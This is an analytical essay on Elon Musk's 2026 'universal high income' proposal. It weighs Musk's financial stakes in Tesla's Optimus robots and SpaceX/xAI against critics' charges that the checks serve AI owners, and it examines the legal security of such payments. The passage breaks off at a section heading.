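# The Charge That Musk's "Universal High Income" Serves the Owners of AI and Robots

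## What Musk proposed in April 2026

Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income", in which the US government would send people checks large enough to live well on without working. Critics charge that the idea serves the owners of AI and robots more than the workers the machines would replace. Musk's companies build both AI and robots, so in the critics' view he would collect the profits of automation while the public paid for its effects.

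The charge came from both the press and Congress. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* called the checks "the least he can do", given what Musk stands to earn once Optimus, the humanoid robot that his car company Tesla is developing, starts replacing human workers. Some members of Congress who favor cash payments were also wary. "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business," said Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, who has introduced a bill for a basic-income pilot, in Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires' UBI support* (2026). Hamilton (2026) made the accusation in the headline of an opinion essay for The Hill, *Musk's 'universal high income' serves tech oligarchs more than workers*. Musk certainly has a financial interest. Besides Tesla, he runs SpaceX and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite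 his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*, put his fortune above $1.1 trillion in June. Musk proposed little, and how much his interest counts against the proposal depends first on what it contained.

### Two sentences and a penthouse

Musk published the proposal on X, the social network he owns, shortly after midnight on Friday 17 April 2026, and pinned it to the top of his account, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. Some commentators, including Widerquist in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, date it to Thursday 16 April. Widerquist signed his commentary in New Orleans, which is an hour behind Washington, so the post would have appeared there late on Thursday evening.

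Musk made the proposal in a two-sentence post, quoted in full in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*. He called a "Universal HIGH INCOME", which the federal government would pay by check, the "best way" to respond to job losses from AI. He predicted that there would be no inflation because the output of AI and robots would grow "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". The post had more than 32 million views within hours, according to the Washington Times (2026), and 68 million by the time Moneywise published *Elon Musk says AI will create so much wealth*.

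The first sentence is a recommendation. Musk did not compare the checks with any other policy, so "best" is only his assertion, though he could have made a case for unconditional payments. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) that American unemployment insurance depends on a record of past employment. A young person who never finds a first job has no such record but would still receive an unconditional payment.

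The second sentence is a forecast about prices. It relies on the familiar economic principle that prices generally rise when spending grows faster than the supply of things to buy, and fall when supply grows faster. If the money supply grows by 10% in a year, output grows by 50%, and each dollar changes hands as often as before, the average price drops by about 27%, because 1.1 divided by 1.5 is 0.73. Musk had reasoned this way before. Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 he expected "significant deflation" from AI and robotics because he thought the money supply could not keep up with output.

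After the April post he went a step further and presented the checks as a remedy for falling prices. If robots raise output, he wrote, "you must issue dollars to people" or face "massive disinflation", a remark that appears in Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* and that hints at newly created money as the source of the funds. (Disinflation strictly means a slower rise in prices. He seems to have meant a fall.)

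This reasoning holds only if output grows faster than the money supply in every year that the checks go out. If the government starts paying a high income while the robots are still in testing, prices would rise by the same reasoning. Rogelberg reports that Optimus has already had several production delays.

In a reply on X, a user asked Musk what would decide who gets the penthouse suite if everybody has a billion dollars and money means nothing. NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* quotes his answer that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", since output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy". He recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels for a picture of that future. They are science fiction about a society in which superintelligent machines have ended scarcity.

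Taken literally, several orders of magnitude means a thousandfold or more. The Miami Herald reports that Musk's projection for Optimus is a factor of 10 to 100. Moneywise cites a far lower estimate from the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add only about 1% to the economy by 2035, although he made that estimate in 2024 and AI has advanced a great deal since. Musk also didn't address who would get the top floor with the view of the park, which somebody would still have to decide even if a vastly richer country built many more towers.

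### What Musk left out

Musk gave no amount or schedule. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026) interprets the checks as "recurring", but he wrote only of "checks".

Musk also did not make clear who would receive the payments, and readers interpreted him differently. eWeek took him to mean every citizen. The Washington Times wrote of direct payments to Americans displaced by AI, and Hamilton wrote of payouts to people who lose their jobs to AI. The wording allows both readings, since "universal" ordinarily means everybody but the stated purpose is to deal with unemployment. The two differ greatly in scale. Employers announced slightly more than 27,000 AI-linked job cuts in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas reported by the Miami Herald, while the United States has some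 340 million residents. The word "universal" and Musk's earlier statements favor the broader reading, but a critic could reasonably have assumed the narrower one.

In the post, Musk mentioned the money supply but gave no other indication of where the money would come from. Widerquist, who supports a large basic income, faulted Musk for not adding that the richest Americans, anywhere from the top 1% to the top 20%, should accept higher taxes. Musk did not name a bill either, although he could have endorsed Watson Coleman's pilot.

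These last omissions bear directly on the charge of self-interest. A high income could cost Musk a great deal if Congress financed it with a tax on AI profits, but very little if Congress used taxes on wages. Nobody can tell from the post which he had in mind.

### Basic income and high income

Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, regardless of income or whether they work. Recipients will probably pay tax on anything they earn on top of it. Widerquist explains that the payment would therefore be the lowest income anyone in the country could have, whereas the lowest possible income now is zero. Proposals usually set the amount near the cost of basic needs. The United States has never tried it nationally, but Americans have run 163 pilot programs, according to a Stanford Basic Income Lab count cited in Rogelberg's article. These mostly pay modest sums to people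 on low incomes.

Universal high income is Musk's name for government payments to everyone that are large enough for a high standard of living without work. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, writes that a basic income guarantees a financial minimum, while Musk's version depends on an economy productive enough for everyone to live far above it. According to Fox Business, a basic income covers essentials while recipients keep working, whereas many supporters of a high income want to eliminate the need for a job.

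Widerquist is unimpressed by the new label. "Basic" can mean just enough for basic needs, which differs from a high income. But it can also mean the base to which a person's other income is added, however high that base is. In that sense, a universal high income is a generous basic income, which he and other advocates have wanted for decades. He is right about the form of the policy, but its size still matters to the question of who would pay. Widerquist and the economist Jack Rossbach estimate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of US economic output. Musk's proposal gives no amount, so its cost can't be estimated in the same way.

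### From forecast to recommendation

Musk has been predicting something like this for ten years. In November 2016 he told CNBC that there was "a pretty good chance we end up with a universal basic income" because of automation (Morris, 2016, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*). He was firmer at the World Government Summit in Dubai the following February, where he said that robots would leave fewer and fewer jobs that people do better, that almost everything would become very cheap, and that some kind of basic income was "going to be necessary" (Basic Income Earth Network [BIEN], 2017). He stressed that he was predicting these things, not wishing for them. He also thought it would be easier to provide people with an income than to replace the sense of meaning many of them get from employment.

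Tesla had no humanoid robot at that point, though it was already working on self-driving cars and more automated factories. When Musk disclosed the robot project in 2021, he again spoke of the need for a universal income and acknowledged that the robot would probably replace human workers. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) recall this in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, their report on the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Musk used a different term at the summit, telling Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, "We won't have universal basic income. We'll have universal high income." He called the result a leveler but did not explain how the two incomes differ.

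In May 2024, Musk told the VivaTech conference in Paris by video link that, in what he called the benign scenario, probably nobody would have a job, everybody would have a universal high income, and there would be no shortage of goods or services. *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become 'kinda like a hobby'* (Pringle, 2024) reports that he judged this outcome "probably 80% likely" and warned that humanity would be in "deep trouble" if things went badly. The 80% was his personal opinion, and he gave no calculation to support it. It covers the whole scenario, including abundance, so it is not an estimate of the chance that Congress would vote for the payments.

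Universal income did not come up when Musk spoke at Davos on 22 January 2026, though he did talk of "abundance for all". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, his interviewer, BlackRock chief executive Larry Fink, asked more than once how the gains could be broad. Musk replied that this would happen naturally, because companies selling AI would want as many customers as possible and its cost was falling fast. He was addressing who would get to use AI, and did not say how people without a wage would pay for it or who would own the companies selling it.

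Three months later, Musk proposed federal checks, which are one way to close the first of those gaps. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) describes the April post as apparently his most explicit endorsement of delivering the income by check. He had mostly spoken of universal high income as something that would arrive along with the robots, but in April he called on the government to provide it.

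By the autumn, Musk was forecasting again. On 29 September 2026, standing beside President Trump outside the West Wing after a lunch for technology executives, he said that "by FAR the most likely outcome" was an age of abundance with a universal high income (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). He then promised everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself, and a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs had always changed, giving the example of the people who once calculated bank interest by hand (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He also pointed out that unemployment had not risen. This is hard to reconcile with his April post, which was meant to address unemployment caused by AI. He may expect jobs to change in the near term and vanish later, but he did not say so,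 and Kanchwala's account does not include any mention of federal checks.

### Objections that do not turn on motive

Much of the criticism would apply no matter who made the proposal. On inflation, Widerquist called Musk's forecast possible but "wishful thinking" as a way to fund payments year after year. *What Would Henry George Say?* (Dramé 2026) added that the checks might push up the price of land, because its supply cannot grow to meet demand as the supply of manufactured goods can. On cost, Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that the scheme would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". Fox Business reported his view alongside that of Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a basic income and wanted universal income from AI as soon as possible. On work incentives, Reason argued that unconditional cash leads people to work less, and that a generous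 check would keep them at home just when they needed to look for new kinds of work.

In one of the first replies on X, the influencer Richard Heart suggested that a government could withhold the payments for political reasons, The Washington Times reported. Others asked what would replace the sense of purpose that people get from a job. Musk has been raising the problem of purpose himself since Dubai, and Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he warned that a high universal income could bring social unrest.

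## What Musk would gain from automation

Almost everything Musk could gain from automation would come through his shares in two companies. Tesla builds the robots, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, has owned xAI since February 2026. His salary hardly matters, as SpaceX has paid him $54,080 a year since 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*.

### The Tesla stake

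Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to its annual report, counts 717.1 million Tesla shares as Musk's at the end of 2025, or 20.3% of the company. He already owned 413.2 million through a trust, and the other 304.0 million are options from a 2018 pay award, which let him buy shares at a fixed price. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, gives Tesla's closing share price on 3 December 2026 as $424.76. At that price the holding would be worth about $305 billion before the cost of using the options, if Musk has neither bought nor sold shares since the end of 2025.

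Press reports from November 2025, such as Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk's Record $1 Tn Pay Package*, give a smaller stake of roughly 15%. The difference seems to come from the 2018 options, which a Delaware court had struck down. The 413.2 million shares in Musk's trust and the 96 million that Tesla's board had given him under an interim award come to about 15%. He forfeited the interim shares in April 2026, and Tesla's count now includes the options instead.

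### The 2025 pay award

On 6 November 2025, five months before Musk's post about the checks, Tesla's shareholders approved a new award that could greatly increase this stake. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) records 1.89 billion votes in favor and 565 million against. Texas law allowed Musk to vote his own shares. The advisory firms Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis had both recommended voting against the award, according to the pay consultancy Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025).

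The award covers 423,743,904 shares, about 12% of Tesla, in 12 equal blocks of 35.3 million. Musk earns a block when Tesla reaches both a market value target and an operating milestone. The first market value target is $2 trillion. The next nine rise in steps of $500 billion to $6.5 trillion, and the last two are $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion. Tesla's average market value must meet each target over both six months and 30 days.

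Four of the 12 operating milestones concern products:

- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

The other eight milestones are levels of yearly profit, from $50 billion to $400 billion, before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items. Any milestone can be paired with any market value.

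The award therefore rewards Musk directly for delivering robots, and its self-driving goals reward him for automating the work of drivers. He could in principle earn 11 of the 12 blocks without delivering a million robots, if Tesla met every other milestone. But it is difficult to see how a carmaker would reach $400 billion in profit without selling a great deal of automation. Meridian puts Tesla's profit on a similar measure at $13 billion when the board designed the award.

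The press called this a $1 trillion package, which is roughly its value if Tesla reaches every target. Musk has to pay Tesla $334.09 for each share he earns, the share price on the day of the grant, so he profits only from the rise above that price. Meridian calculates that after this payment he would keep 347.9 million shares, worth $914.8 billion at a market value of $8.5 trillion. Shares he earns in the first five years become fully his in March 2033 and later ones in September 2035, generally on condition that he is still a senior executive at Tesla.

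### Where Optimus stands

Musk has said that Optimus could eventually make up about 80% of Tesla's value. The figure came up again at the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026, this time as a share of revenue, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The two claims differ because a company's value depends on expected profits as well as sales. If Tesla reached the top of the award's scale, 80% of its value would be $6.8 trillion, about four times what the whole company was worth in December.

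Optimus production is still small. Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) reported that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week in September. The hands were breaking, suppliers could not keep up, and the robots' AI struggled to apply what it had learned to new situations. A month later Tesla announced that it had started production on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. It called the operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) noted.

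Tesla designed the Fremont lines to make a million robots a year and has begun building a larger robot factory in Austin, Texas. In October, Musk told investors that customer shipments could be ready in 2027 (Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). In December, he told shareholders to expect a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He expected the first deliveries to outside customers at about the end of that year. The first robots would mostly do dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, and home use would come later.

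Tesla would need 38 years to make a million robots at 500 a week, but only one year at Fremont's planned capacity. The award runs until September 2035, nearly eight years after the first planned deliveries. The delays so far are a good reason to doubt Musk's forecasts about abundance, but a much weaker reason to doubt that he can meet the robot milestone.

### What an extra $1 trillion would be worth to him

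Suppose that Optimus adds $1 trillion to Tesla's market value and nothing else changes. 刘 gives a market value of about $1.68 trillion on 3 December, so the new total would be $2.68 trillion. At $424.76 a share, $1.68 trillion corresponds to about 3.96 billion shares. Tesla's own count for the end of 2025 gives the same number after subtracting the interim shares that Musk forfeited and adding his options. The extra $1 trillion would therefore raise the share price by about $252.50.

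| Musk's holding | Shares (millions) | Part of Tesla | Gain from the extra $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the award | 717.1 | 18.1% | $181 billion |
| With two of the 12 blocks | 787.7 | 19.9% | $199 billion |
| With the whole award | 1,140.9 | 28.8% | $288 billion |

The first row shows 18.1% instead of 20.3% because the total includes the award shares, which Tesla has already issued but Musk has not earned. Leaving them out, as Tesla does in its ownership table, gives a gain of $203 billion. The calculation ignores tax and assumes that Musk keeps all his shares and pays the $334.09 a share in cash.

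The middle row is the most realistic version of "after the award". At $2.68 trillion, Tesla would have passed the first two market-value targets, $2 trillion and $2.5 trillion. Musk would earn two blocks if the company had also met two operating milestones, one of which could be a million robots. Those blocks would bring him about $6 billion more than the table shows, from the rise in Tesla's shares from $334.09 to $424.76 before the robots added anything. The last row applies only once Tesla has reached $8.5 trillion, and shows how much a further $1 trillion would then be worth to him.

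Musk would gain roughly $205 billion from the first trillion, about $181 billion of it from shares and options he already has. The rest would come from the award, which gets most of the attention. If shareholders had rejected the award, he would still have had an enormous financial interest in the success of Optimus.

### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk's stake in xAI and its Grok models is now held through his shares in SpaceX. xAI took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired both on 2 February 2026. Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), which appeared four days after his post. SpaceX's prospectus, filed on 20 May, put his voting power at 85.1%. He has so many votes because he holds 93.6% of a class of shares with ten votes each (investingLive, 2026).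 Tesla also has a small stake in SpaceX, because it had agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI before the merger and received SpaceX shares for the money.

The combined company was valued at $1.25 trillion at the time of the merger (Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*). SpaceX then sold shares to the public and began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June at $150 a share. Its market value passed $2 trillion, and estimates of Musk's fortune rose to between $1.1 trillion and $1.26 trillion (The News International's *Here's what has Elon Musk built on his way to $1 trillion?*, 2026).

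The sale set a high market price on shares Musk already owned, but it did not pay him a trillion dollars. The rise in SpaceX's valuation from $1.25 trillion to $2 trillion added about $315 billion to the value of his 42% stake, or slightly less after allowing for the new shares SpaceX sold. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) gives his holding as 5.57 billion shares, which would be worth $835 billion at $150 each, so most of the first trillion-dollar fortune was SpaceX stock.

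Only part of that is a bet on AI, and the share price doesn't show how much. The AI division accounted for $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion that SpaceX invested in equipment and facilities in the first quarter of 2026. It has also been losing money, including $6.4 billion in 2025, while the Starlink satellite internet service brought in nearly 70% of the company's revenue (Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*). SpaceX has also promised Musk an award of 15 blocks of 66.7 million shares each. To earn them all, he would have to raise the company's value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, so this award is not directly tied to replacing workers on Earth.

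SpaceX also earns money from other companies' AI. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with xAI, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Musk could therefore profit from the automation of office work even if companies choose a rival's models over Grok.

Tesla and SpaceX may merge. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, told shareholders in December that merger talks were making progress but had not produced an agreement. A merger could affect Musk's pay award. If another party takes control of Tesla, the board uses only market value to decide which blocks of the award Musk has earned, and the million-robot target no longer applies. He loses any unearned blocks. At Tesla's December market value of $1.68 trillion, he would lose all of them, though a buyer might pay more. A merger with SpaceX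 would count as a change of control only under certain terms.

### What critics could have known in the spring

The terms of the Tesla award and the xAI merger were public when Musk wrote his post on 17 April. Tesla's updated ownership table followed around the end of that month, and the SpaceX prospectus on 20 May. These disclosures were enough to support Semafor's remark about what he would earn from Optimus. Musk's fortune reached a trillion dollars in June, production on the Fremont lines began in the autumn, and talk of deliveries in late 2027 came in December. Later writers can use these three facts to support the charge, but they were not part of the critics' case in April and May.

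Musk's wealth also consists mostly of stock that he has not sold. It would shrink if investors lost faith in the robots, and he could hardly sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of shares without pushing down the price. He has to keep any award shares for five years after earning them. He can still borrow against some of his stock, since he may pledge 207.5 million of his Tesla shares as security for personal loans, according to Tesla. At the end of 2025, such loans to all of Tesla's directors and executives came to less than 1% of the value of the shares they had pledged, so there was little sign of heavy borrowing.

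### Gaining from robots and gaining from checks

Musk could make all of these gains even if the government never sent a check. When a factory buys Optimus robots to replace workers, the money goes to Tesla. Investors then expect higher profits, and Tesla's share price rises. The value of the checks themselves to Musk is the difference between what he would gain with them and what he would gain from the same robots without them.

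The checks might leave Musk better off, because people who had lost their wages could keep buying what the robots produce, and voters with a secure income might be less eager to restrict automation. But they might also leave him worse off, depending on how they were funded. If Congress financed them with a tax that reduced the value of Optimus by a fifth, his $181 billion gain in the example would fall to $145 billion. A public stake in AI companies, like the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would dilute his holding in any company that had to issue new shares to the public. Because the source of the money is undecided, the company filings cannot show which of these effects would be larger.

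Musk connects the robots and the income when he speaks to investors. At the December meeting, he described superintelligence combined with humanoid robots as the only path he could foresee to a good future, and said it could bring a universal high income, 凤凰网 reported. The promise of a high income helps him present Optimus as good for everyone, including the people it replaces, which is useful to a company selling robots even if the income payments never add to its profits.

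## Semafor and newsletter critics: the robot maker and the checks

On 24 April 2026, a week after Musk's post, Semafor ran a short item calling the checks "the least he can do", given the money he would make once Optimus started replacing all human jobs. Semafor made this point in one sentence and used the rest of the item to explain Musk's idea and object to it on other grounds.

The sentence is about fairness. It implies that a man who grows rich by replacing workers should at least back an income for them. Nothing in the item suggests that Musk designed the checks to enrich himself. The remark is a little generous to him, because he offered none of his own money.

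Semafor's main objection is that such plans show "a lack of imagination and a misunderstanding of human nature". It argues that people have never used new tools to keep life as it was, or they would still be hunter-gatherers, a way of life it jokingly calls the original basic income system. It expects people to keep finding things to do and inventing new things to value. Its example is the NFT, a digital certificate of ownership that buyers briefly paid large sums for. The NFT is a poor example of something that gives millions of people a wage, though it does show that people can put a price on almost anything.

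Other critics of Musk's post also doubted that jobs would disappear. Sanjeev Sanyal, who had warned about bankruptcy, conceded that AI would cause "dislocation" but expected it to create new jobs in the medium term, eWeek reported. Reason denied that AI would produce a "jobless dystopia". Widerquist noted that American unemployment is no higher than it was in the 1960s, despite half a century of enormous automation. He thinks the real damage has been low wages, inequality and insecure work.

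That record is good evidence about machines that could do part of what workers do, but weaker evidence about a robot that can do all of it, because such a robot could also take the newly invented jobs. The two halves of Semafor's item are therefore hard to reconcile. If Optimus replaces all human jobs, people will not earn a living from new pursuits, and if new jobs keep appearing, far fewer people will need the checks.

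### "A leash"

An essay in the newsletter AI Weekly makes a much stronger charge, calling an income paid by those who automated your job "a leash". In its account, people lose their work and then their skills, and end up depending on payments shaped by the same companies that replaced them. The complaint is about power, so it could hold even if the payments were generous.

The essay relies on Bélisle-Pipon's 2025 academic article *AI, universal basic income, and power*, which argues that technology leaders promote basic income to win a "social license", or public acceptance, for AI throughout society. Bélisle-Pipon borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "symbolic violence" for domination that needs no force because the people under it accept it as natural. In this case, the public would come to see the owners of AI as generous providers, and the recipients would be "passive beneficiaries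 of a system that they have little control over".

The article came out 14 months before Musk's post. It quotes his 2024 remarks about a universal high income but is mostly about a minimal payment. It also offers little evidence about dependence. The experiment it discusses gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month between 2020 and 2023, while a comparison group received $50. The money helped with housing and groceries but did not significantly improve job quality, education or overall health. This is a fair reason to doubt that cash alone can make up for lost work. But the participants could still look for jobs, and the payments were temporary, so the results cannot show how people would behave if a check were their only possible income for life.

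Writers with very different politics share the worry. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London's Policy Lab, responded to Musk's remarks at a Saudi-US investment forum in November 2025 by predicting a sum "enough to live on but not enough to challenge those in power". On the right, Blaze Media's *Universal basic income is a dangerous delusion* names Musk and predicts that passive recipients will be "governed by the people who control the payments".

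*The Great AI Con*, a post on a blogging site run by the publisher Springer Nature, states the principle "He who pays controls" and applies it to a case in which AI corporations fund the income, directly or indirectly. Under Musk's proposal, however, those corporations would not send the money.

### Who would control the terms

Even if taxes on Tesla and SpaceX paid for the federal checks, Congress would decide who qualified and how much they received, and a federal agency would make the payments. Companies already pay taxes that help fund the government, and this does not let them choose whose benefits to stop. To use the checks to control the people who receive them, the companies' owners would also have to control the terms that the government sets.

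The charge fits Sam Altman's proposal better than Musk's. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, now favors "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). An AI company that ran such a scheme could change the service, limit what people did with it or close an account. People could spend cash from the Treasury anywhere, including on a rival's product or a donation to a politician who wants to break up Tesla.

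There are some reasons to think owners could influence the government's terms. Bélisle-Pipon cites Musk's involvement in federal policymaking as an example of technology leaders' growing political reach. Musk has had a direct role in cutting federal spending, and LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* acknowledges that his plans to use AI in government could be a pretext for shrinking the safety net. Musk also seems to dislike some public handouts. In August 2026 he complained on X about the free bread of ancient Rome, and Novak (2026), writing in Gizmodo, took him to be implying that it helped bring down the empire.

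A more general reason is that if wages disappeared, so would most of the taxes on them, and the Treasury would have to collect much more from the companies that owned the machines. Suppose five AI companies each supplied a tenth of federal revenue. If one of them threatened to cut investment, Congress would worry more than it does when an ordinary company makes that threat today. The companies could use that position to bargain for lower taxes, which would leave less money for the checks.

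But this is still far from control. A company that wins a tax cut makes everyone's check smaller, which is serious, but it does not gain the power to punish a particular critic. Owners who want different things from Congress may also cancel out some of each other's influence. And politicians do not reliably follow technology leaders on this subject. Smith (2026), in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, recounts how a two-year program for more than 100 low-income residents of a California city inspired cash payments in cities across 35 states. Republicans then tried to ban these payments. Musk and Altman had both spoken in favor of a universal income, but that did not protect the programs.

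The premise is therefore plausible if it means that owners would influence taxes and the size of the payments. None of these critics shows that owners could decide who gets paid, which is what the image of a leash suggests.

### The government as the one holding the leash

A more careful version of the argument does not involve the companies. Ballan (2026), in *Universal High Income Sounds Wonderful Until You Ask Who Signs the Check*, accepts that Musk is sincere and that the government would pay, but finds that arrangement alarming in itself. Ballan argues that workers have some power because they can refuse to work. In a fully automated economy, nobody would need their labor, so a strike would achieve nothing, and the government would control everyone's livelihood. It could put pressure on a protest organizer without arresting her, by reviewing her eligibility, adding a condition about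 civic participation, or letting her appeal drag on for eleven months.

Ballan also draws on research into states funded by oil and similar revenue, which suggests that governments become less accountable when they do not need their citizens' taxes. A government funded by a few AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason. The comparison is suggestive, but many of those states were never democracies, and Americans would still have the vote.

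Automation would end the power to strike whether or not anyone received a check. A worker whom Optimus had replaced, and who got nothing from the government, would be no freer than one with a federal income, and would be poorer. While some jobs remain, an unconditional payment would reduce dependence on employers, because people could afford to turn down bad work. The dependency argument is therefore a better reason to examine the checks' legal terms, or to prefer some other way of sharing the gains, than to reject the checks in favor of nothing.

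### What a legal entitlement could do

If Congress enacted Widerquist's unconditional version of the income, officials would have no grounds for reviewing a protester's eligibility, since citizenship would be enough. But Congress could later remove that protection by rewriting the law.

Social Security, the federal pension program, shows the limits of the protection a statute gives. Beneficiaries have a legal right to the payments set out in the law, but Congress can change the amounts and the conditions, as the Congressional Research Service (2014) explains. The leading case concerns Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant who paid Social Security taxes from 1936 until he retired in 1955. The government deported him a year later for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. His checks of $55.60 a month stopped because a 1954 law took benefits away from deported people, according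 to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Nestor sued and lost. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court held that workers have no "accrued property rights" in their benefits, because such rights would deprive the program of the flexibility to adapt to changing conditions. The Constitution still forbids purely arbitrary cuts. But Nestor had paid into the system for 19 years, so people who received a universal high income without contributing would have a weaker claim than his.

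The legal scholar Charles Reich responded to cases like this in a 1964 article, "The New Property". According to Wikipedia's article on *Flemming v. Nestor*, he argued that people rely on Social Security as a substitute for private property, and that the government should not be able to revoke it through anything resembling a loyalty oath. Such a rule would address much of Ballan's worry about protesters, but Congress could still cut everyone's payment equally.

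Alaska has made such a cut. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the Permanent Fund, an investment fund built from oil revenue. Ballan praises the dividend as a share of something people own, in contrast to a check that depends on someone's goodwill. But in 2016, after the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for the dividend under the usual formula, Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of it, leaving $695.65 million. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what they had expected, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017).

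A state senator and two former legislators sued the state. The judges unanimously upheld the veto, ruling that spending from the fund's income must go through the normal budget process, even though a statute set the formula for the dividend. Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes one side's complaint that a governor or legislature could now ignore a law requiring the payments.

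Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017) reported that Walker said he had not enjoyed the decision but felt he had no choice. In Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), the state's attorney general described the background as a "fiscal crisis". So the dividend shrank because the state was short of money, without a plot by oil companies or a campaign against dissenters, and even though nearly every voter in Alaska stood to lose. A US president cannot veto single items in a budget, so one official could not cut a federal payment the same way, but a majority in Congress could if the president agreed.

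A constitutional right would be a stronger protection. After the ruling in Alaska, the senator who had sued urged legislators to put the dividend formula into the state constitution, where a governor could not veto it. At the federal level, an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which would make it very hard for supporters to pass and just as hard for the owners of AI to repeal.

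Ballan agrees that a constitutional guarantee would help enormously, but objects that governments have suspended, reinterpreted or failed to fund such guarantees in emergencies. That is true, but shares and savings also depend on the state, because courts have to enforce property rights. Ballan himself describes how people in Lebanon lost access to their own bank deposits. No arrangement could make people fully independent of the state, so it is more useful to compare how hard each one would be to take away.

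The size of the check matters here as well, although Ballan says that even a million dollars a year would be "the same cage with a nicer view". People could save part of a high income, which they could not do if the income covered only basic needs. Someone who saved a quarter of each check would have a year's living expenses after three years, and could get through an interruption in payments or pay a lawyer to challenge it. Musk has discouraged saving. When the investor Ray Dalio praised new savings accounts for American newborns, Musk called them a nice gesture but said nobody would need to save because there would be a universal high income.

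## Brian Hamilton in The Hill: the public would pay for the companies' effects

Hamilton's essay of 2 May 2026 is the fullest statement of the charge against Musk from the weeks after the April post. Hamilton worried more about the people who would pay for the checks, while the critics who called the checks a leash worried about the people who would receive them.

Hamilton founded Sageworks, a financial-technology company now called Abrigo, and Inmates to Entrepreneurs, which helps people with criminal records start businesses. He warns readers not to treat a successful entrepreneur as an expert on public policy, since nobody would put Michael Jordan in charge of NASA because he can dunk a basketball. The warning is fair, but it also applies to Hamilton, since he is an entrepreneur himself.

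### Four claims

The essay makes four claims about Musk and other AI leaders, which are easier to judge separately:

- People who predict mass job loss from AI will "gain financially if the rest of us think the sky will fall".
- Government payouts "could reduce resistance to rapid automation", which would benefit the companies that build and use AI.
- Companies that take jobs away should "pay people from your own pocket, not my pocket".
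- A few oligarchs should not decide "at their own discretion" what everyone else receives.

Hamilton does not explain how a frightening forecast would make money. It could plausibly do so by raising Tesla's share price. But frightened voters may also ask for taxes and regulation, which would hurt these companies. Hamilton also mentions that Sam Altman, who once spent $14 million on a study of basic income, had just changed his mind about the idea. Altman runs a company with much the same interest in automation as Musk's, so having that interest is not enough to make someone support the checks.

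The claim about oligarchs doesn't fit Musk's proposal well, because Congress would set the size of federal checks. It makes more sense as a complaint about wealth. Hamilton thinks inequality already gives a few people far too much control, and a public stake in AI companies would address that more directly than checks or severance pay.

His own remedy is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If AI companies chose to pay displaced workers themselves, their owners would decide what everyone else received. Their money would presumably soften resistance to automation as much as government money would. Congress could take that decision away from the owners by making the payments compulsory, but then the government would be involved again. Hamilton does not say whether he wants the payments to be voluntary or compulsory.

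### If AI replaces few workers

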